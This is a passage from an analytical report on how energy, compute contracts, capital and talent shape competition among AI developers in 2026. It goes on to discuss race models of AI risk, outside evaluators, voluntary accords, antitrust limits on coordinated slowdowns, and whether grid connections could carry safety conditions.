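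Anthropic did not publish the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and buying late would have added $1.7 billion to the quarter's bill, or 17% of Anthropic's compute spending. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would raise a data centre's total cost by less than 5%. The premium covers chips that are already running as well as power, but it roughly measures what a developer pays for not planning far enough ahead.

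Anthropic could afford to spend $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, although it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts that loss with a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. But the third-quarter result included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A laboratory with smaller margins might have had to turn customers away instead of buying the extra compute.

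### Renting from a competitor

All of Anthropic's suppliers in the table except Broadcom develop or sell AI models, or have a subsidiary that does. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. A cloud owner could harm a customer without breaking a contract, by offering the next block of capacity a few months late or keeping the newest chips for its own models.

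Anthropic is most exposed to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. At full delivery, Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX cost about $3.1 billion a month, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If SpaceX unexpectedly gave notice, Anthropic could therefore be without that compute for 9 to 15 months before replacements arranged on that schedule arrived.

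SpaceX would also lose a great deal. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. To replace $3.1 billion of monthly rent, SpaceXAI would have to win business equal to more than half of Anthropic's own revenue, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month in that quarter, and would then have to pay the cost of serving the new customers. In Besanson's model, a supplier that competes with its customers faces this choice, and at these rents refusing to supply them looks unprofitable.

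That protection depends on SpaceX having nobody else to rent to. If another company would pay the same price for the same chips, SpaceX would lose only the rent for the weeks it took to change tenants. The tenant is therefore safest when capacity is plentiful, but it also needs the protection least then because it could more easily rent elsewhere.

Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD) and has spent years on software that moves work between them. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought this gave it more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have. Having several suppliers helps much less if they are all short of power at once, since none would have spare capacity.

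The suppliers' investments in Anthropic also give them a reason to keep it financially healthy. Amazon may invest up to $25 billion more, and its stake is capped at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. But Amazon's share of Anthropic's profit would be at most 12%, so the rent it collects, more than $10 billion a year, is probably the stronger reason to keep supplying Anthropic.

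### Anthropic starts to buy power

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud owners. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and run. The first one opened in 2026. Anthropic told investors that it signs for data centres early and decides on the chips later because the data centres take longer to arrange but cost much less than the chips inside them.

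Some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five, so one power contract could outlast three or four generations of chips. Some of these agreements have take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also guaranteed a landlord's power purchase contract for up to $500 million, which at $60 per MWh would buy a constant 950 MW for a year.

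In September 2026 Anthropic also took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that neither party had confirmed the deal. The price is $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range for gas engines at the end of 2025, though it includes help with installation. The supplier had ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and they should be ready within two years. Anthropic thus acquired the supplier's place in Caterpillar's order queue, much as other buyers have done with turbines.

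Anthropic told investors that electricity limits data centre construction in several countries, including the United States. It also expects more competition for gas and pipelines. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), pipeline capacity worries the company more than the gas itself. Fuel prices alone should be manageable. Better Data Center Project estimates that 2.5 GW of Anthropic's power will come from on-site gas plants. If those plants run at 70% of capacity, each extra dollar per million British thermal units of gas would cost $130 million to $160 million a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute.

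On-site plants can also break down. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes cracked turbines at xAI's Memphis site and an on-site plant in Virginia that failed in summer 2026, leaving a data centre on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. AI chips can change their power use by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains the equipment. A cloud customer can leave such problems to its provider, as long as the provider keeps the service running.

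### Grid connections that bitcoin miners already had

AI developers can rent from specialist AI clouds and former bitcoin miners instead of the hyperscalers. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, and the winner earns new coins. Mining uses enormous amounts of electricity, so by the early 2020s miners held large grid connections in places with cheap power. The number of new coins per entry halved in April 2024, and several miners found that AI companies would pay more for the connection than mining could earn.

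The miner usually puts up a new building suited to AI chips and leases it with power included. Company announcements from 2025 give the terms of three such leases:

| Landlord and site | Tenant | Power | Length | Total rent | Rent per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, New York | Fluidstack | 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.9 million |
| Cipher Mining, Texas | Amazon | 300 MW | 15 years | $5.5 billion | $1.2 million |
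| Hut 8, Louisiana | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million |

Cipher's rent looks lower partly because its 300 MW may include cooling, while the other two count only IT power. At $1.9 million per megawatt, 1 GW would rent for $1.9 billion a year, more than four times the cost of its electricity at $50 per MWh. The tenant is paying mostly for a building that has a power connection and will be available soon.

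Amazon took one of the three leases directly. Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud, is the tenant in the other two, and Google agreed to support its rent payments in both. Lenders wanted that support because Fluidstack was a young company promising to pay billions of dollars over a decade or more. Epoch AI describes a wider group of five companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, with Google providing conditional support if Fluidstack stopped paying.

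Independent landlords therefore give AI laboratories less of an alternative to the hyperscalers than their number suggests. A hyperscaler is either the tenant or the guarantor in all three leases, although three prominent deals are not a fair sample of the market. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist AI cloud, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Google has an obvious reason to guarantee space for Anthropic, which rents its chips and in which it has invested, but that reason doesn't extend to laboratories that use neither its chips nor its money.

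Hyperscalers do not always take the capacity they discuss with suppliers. The London company Nscale reportedly discussed the same capacity with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft dropped out after reviewing their own needs, and Anthropic took it, according to *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, from the investor forum Vested Finance, which is not a strong source. A small laboratory is in much the same position whichever of the three takes the capacity.

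Some of these deals may fall through. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining finance or permits, or allows one side to withdraw. This includes a $34.9 billion commitment to the specialist cloud Lambda. That commitment ends if Lambda cannot lease a building. Anthropic has enough other suppliers to survive one such failure, but a laboratory that relied on a single specialist cloud for its next model might not.

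### Mistral and the smaller laboratories

In February 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, the leading French developer, told the European Union's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, that access to enough electricity and good data was "essential for effective competition", according to the official summary of their meeting (reported in Comte and Crofts, 2026). He was there to discuss competing with hyperscalers, and Mistral would gain from rules that favoured it, so his statement is a company's argument and not a finding.

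Mistral has secured its own power on a small scale. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a 44 MW data centre south of Paris, and had already announced another 23 MW in Sweden for 2027. The two sites total 67 MW, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Mistral aims for 200 MW in Europe by the end of 2027. It is also a partner in a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris.

Running 200 MW around the clock takes 1.75 TWh a year, about as much as France exported every six days in the first half of 2026, so France can easily spare it. But at Stargate's announced price, 200 MW of AI data centres would cost $10 billion, 12 times Mistral's loan. Mistral's plans therefore look more constrained by money than by electricity, though waiting for a grid connection could still delay them.

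Delay is the best-documented harm. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them. Digital Realty had applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure owned the other. Each had room for about 48 MW, as much as Mistral's French site, and the utility expected to finish upgrading its network in 2028. A small laboratory would rent this kind of building, though the owners here were landlords and the case does not show a laboratory losing a project.

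The shortage has also affected the largest companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because too few powered buildings were ready. According to The Information, OpenAI has looked for sites from Wisconsin to Michigan to get past the power limits at its existing sites. Microsoft's shortage suggests that hyperscalers are not hoarding power to shut out others. A common shortage still hurts small companies more, because they are less able to pay for on-site generators or reserve several sites at once.

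### Energy compared with chips, capital and talent

Energy supply is probably not the main cause of leadership in AI, because Chinese developers are not ahead even though China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. China has few advanced chips, and its companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. A small share of the world's chips was evidently enough for Moonshot to stay near the frontier. This may be partly due to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that relies on distillation can follow the leaders but will find it hard to overtake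 them.

Moonshot also rents computing power, some of it in data centres outside China that can legally buy Nvidia's chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres completely. The estimate indicates how much losing rented computing power could slow a developer, though no private company could cut off a rival as thoroughly as a government can. Moonshot expects to slow down rather than stop, but a developer that releases half as often would probably fall further behind each year.

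Capital is also a large part of the explanation. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its commitments are nearly seven times its cash, so it also depends on lenders and suppliers trusting its future revenue. Broadcom is financing up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9%, with the interest added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed all of it at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading laboratories, provided that richer companies bear part of the risk. Few suppliers would take that risk for a start-up with no revenue.

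Money and electricity are not enough to build a leading model. Amazon has one of the largest AI sites in the world and more cash than any laboratory. Yet by Raschka's calculation its Ergo, the best American model that anyone can download, was six months behind the frontier, twice as far as Moonshot's. Amazon may have better models that it does not offer for download, but it invests in Anthropic and resells its models, which suggests that it could not easily match them. The most likely reasons are Anthropic's skilled researchers and accumulated know-how.

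Access to customers seems to matter less for frontier AI developers than the AI Now Institute expected in 2025. Google and Microsoft can put their models into products that billions of people already use, but Anthropic still grew faster than almost any company before it. Anthropic did get help from Amazon, a competitor, since over 100,000 customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud.

Bitcoin miners held hundreds of megawatts of connected power years before most AI developers were looking for it. Power is the resource that matters most under the energy explanation, yet none of the miners became a frontier AI developer. They lacked the chips, the researchers and the money to acquire either, so they leased their sites to companies that had them.

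## What fewer developers would mean for oversight and safety

If control of energy kept smaller companies out and left only two or three developers at the frontier, those developers might feel less pressure to cut corners, and governments would have fewer companies to watch. But the remaining companies would also be richer, more influential and harder to replace. Of these effects, economists have mostly studied the pressure to cut corners, using models of a race.

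### A race in which precautions slow a team down

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
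- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

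Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The extra risk costs it ε/n, because its own carelessness matters only if it wins. Gain and cost balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, so each takes less care.

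If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of the value a team loses when a rival wins. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most care the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Adding teams usually narrows the gap, which lowers this limit.

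These are the chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is, because no team can see that a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

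### The assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that a disaster is a total loss for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In the model, a single developer would therefore take every precaution, since it would have no rival to beat and everything to lose. But a real monopolist whose mistakes mostly hurt other people could be careless even without competition.

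*To regulate or not* (2019) instead models companies that move faster by skipping safety steps but bear all the risk themselves. Such a company has its own reason to be careful, however many rivals it has. Real accidents probably involve a mix of private and shared harm. A company with a faulty product loses customers, while a stolen or uncontrollable AI model could harm everybody.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once. So far, the leader has not taken everything, since Anthropic grew quickly after OpenAI had gained a large lead. Companies can also change their safety levels when they see what a rival does.

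### What later models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that divide their computing between customers, safety and research on more capable models. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative risk by at least

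Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start helps, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs the threshold is 8.3% a month. A rule that bound every lab equally would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because nobody would lose ground to a rival.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
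|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table can indicate how risk changes with the number of labs but not how large the risk is. Losing one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 points, while the common rule lowers it by 69. Halving the value of a head start, with three labs still racing, cuts the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing a lab. Gan's results therefore only weakly support concentration as a safety policy, because other measures reduce risk as much or far more.

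Gan also assumes that each lab keeps the same computing capacity when the number of labs changes, but under foreclosure through energy the survivors would have the electricity that the excluded companies wanted. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to that case by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. When more firms share the pool, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Building the technology is worthwhile for the firms on average until their number passes a critical level, after which they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that level. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and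 a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

Even if only two developers remain, they may still race at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

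Fudenberg and Koh's model also qualifies the warning about information. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risk. In their model, a firm can speed up when a rival breaks a pause, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from breaking it. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, so pausing is harder to sustain. Outside inspectors therefore help most when the companies are already trying to hold back.

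Even with fewer American developers, foreign competition would remain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as the two players, and on that view reducing the number of American companies from five to two would not end the main race.

### Why a small field could be easier to oversee

The practical case for concentration is that outside evaluators could work inside a larger share of developers if there were fewer companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).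 METR now works inside both companies. If few people can do this job well, covering two developers is more realistic than covering ten.

Agreements are also much easier to reach among six companies than among 60. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results.

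Having few companies made it easy to sign the accord, but it did not make them accept a demanding promise. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, as Gan notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

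### Why a small field could be harder to control

A government that depends on two or three companies has less freedom to punish them. It may need their models for its own work, and most people who understand those models work for the companies. Aluminium is a mild precedent. The 1912 court order against Alcoa did not cover the power covenants because Alcoa had not disclosed them. In 1950 Judge Knox decided against breaking up Alcoa, partly because few people outside three companies knew how to run an aluminium business.

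The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there with the companies' consent. If one of five developers withdrew access, METR could still work with the other four, and the public could compare that company with its rivals. If one of two withdrew, evaluators would lose access to half of the frontier developers.

Concentration could also shut out a safer newcomer, as it would have shut out Anthropic if the field had closed in 2020. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI was already well ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company meant to start a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices would attract staff and customers and push other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei has an interest in this account,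 but the mechanism is plausible, and it works only if staff can choose between developers.

Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on others if it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead as well as the public.

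The remaining objection is about power more than accidents. Businesses, schools and governments could come to depend on the same few models, and the owners would decide who could use them, on what terms and for which purposes. Even if those owners were careful to prevent disasters, they could have more control over economic and political life than any company should. Race models leave this out because, in them, a working AI is a success no matter who owns it.

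### The evidence from autumn 2026

Several companies held back during the autumn, which makes it possible to ask whether they were competing on safety, coordinating or doing neither.

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI acted without a regulator's order or an agreement from rivals to do the same. The decision counts against the most pessimistic models of an AI race, in which competition drives precautions to zero. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay probably did little harm to its competitive position.

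In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason may be that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The delay carried some commercial risk, because six weeks is about half of the three-month lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese downloadable model.

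Gan's model suggests that a single company's restraint achieves little because its rivals would only partly follow. If one of three labs cut its capability research almost to zero, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

The arrival of outside evaluators looks most like competition on safety, since OpenAI announced its agreements with them a month after Anthropic did. But both companies had signed the accord, which calls for an independent auditor, so OpenAI could have been keeping that promise, matching its rival, or both.

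The exchange about limits was an attempt at coordination. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Developers could respect the limit while capabilities kept rising if they relied less on training that lowers perplexity and more on other kinds.

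Two companies can exchange such objections within days, while a larger group might take much longer. But the two companies have not agreed on a limit, or even on what to measure.

Congress could impose a limit on all developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

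| Proposal | Most relevant feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to Gan's common rule, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also replace evaluators who need a company's permission with ones who do not. Such a law probably would not require a small industry, since regulators already supervise thousands of banks.

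At least five American developers were competing at the frontier when all of this happened, and the leading companies still took some costly precautions. This cannot show how developers would behave if there were only two.

### When an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, because their customers get less and pay more. An agreement to release weaker models, or the same models later, has a similar effect. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

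Safety is an awkward defence under that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheaply designed buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies might do better by arguing that a shared testing standard makes customers trust the product and buy more of it, but that argument is much weaker for a joint decision to slow down.

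A lawsuit filed in September, within days of Amodei's first essay, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown that harmed subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The accusation does not prove that the companies agreed to anything.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption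 (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts were a chosen panel, so their informed opinions may not represent the views of the profession.

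A company that wants antitrust guidance on a joint safety plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge the plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages for ventures that notify the government. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' other research, so it suits shared safety testing but would be little help to an agreement to do less capability research.

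A law or regulation avoids most of this difficulty, since companies that obey a government limit are not agreeing with one another. They may also lobby together for such a limit. A legal limit would bind even a company that refused to join a private pact.

Concentration makes the antitrust problem worse. If there are few enough developers to agree on safety, they could also agree on prices, and customers would have few other suppliers. An antitrust exemption for safety agreements would be least dangerous in an industry with many competitors, but such agreements would also be hardest to reach there. The European Union's antitrust chief said at a conference in September that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

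### Could a power connection carry safety conditions?

A frontier data centre is hard to hide and usually needs a grid connection, so a government could in principle refuse power to a site unless the developer using it accepted inspections or safety tests. But the sites are visible because they are large, regardless of how few companies own them. Epoch AI can already track 99 sites.

President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure was the clearest proposal of this kind. It offered federal land for very large AI data centres supplied by new clean power. Companies that built there would have had to help assess the national security risks of the models they developed on the site. This requirement applied to companies that wanted federal land, so it was closer to a lease condition than to a general rule about electricity. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

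FERC's orders and PJM's proposals on large loads deal with reliability, cost and fair access. FERC probably could not add AI safety on its own. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor had no general authority to stop employment discrimination by the utilities it regulated, because its job was to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. Congress could give FERC a wider role. A state could add its own conditions to its permits, but developers could build elsewhere.

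Even with legal authority, a grid operator would be poorly placed to regulate AI safety. The applicant is often a landlord or cloud owner that applies years before anyone knows which model will run on the site. A company with its own gas plant may not need a grid connection. Cutting off a site that broke the rules would also penalize its other users. When SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, for example, cutting power because one company broke the rules could also shut down the other's computing there.

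Electricity use is also a weak guide to what a developer is doing. Gan's common rule would move computing from capability research to serving customers, but a data centre might draw the same power before and after. An inspector would need to see how the company used its chips, which an electricity meter cannot measure.

Connection records would be more useful for finding sites than for controlling them. PJM already plans a registry of large loads, which FERC's proposed definition would set at 50 MW and above. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 50 MW would run about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI was using. A registry with that threshold would cover most sites large enough to matter, though it would need to add data centres beside power plants, which FERC's definition leaves out. If owners also had to name their main tenants, a safety regulator would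 know where to send its inspectors. Disclosure would cost a small developer far less than having to meet a safety condition before getting any power.
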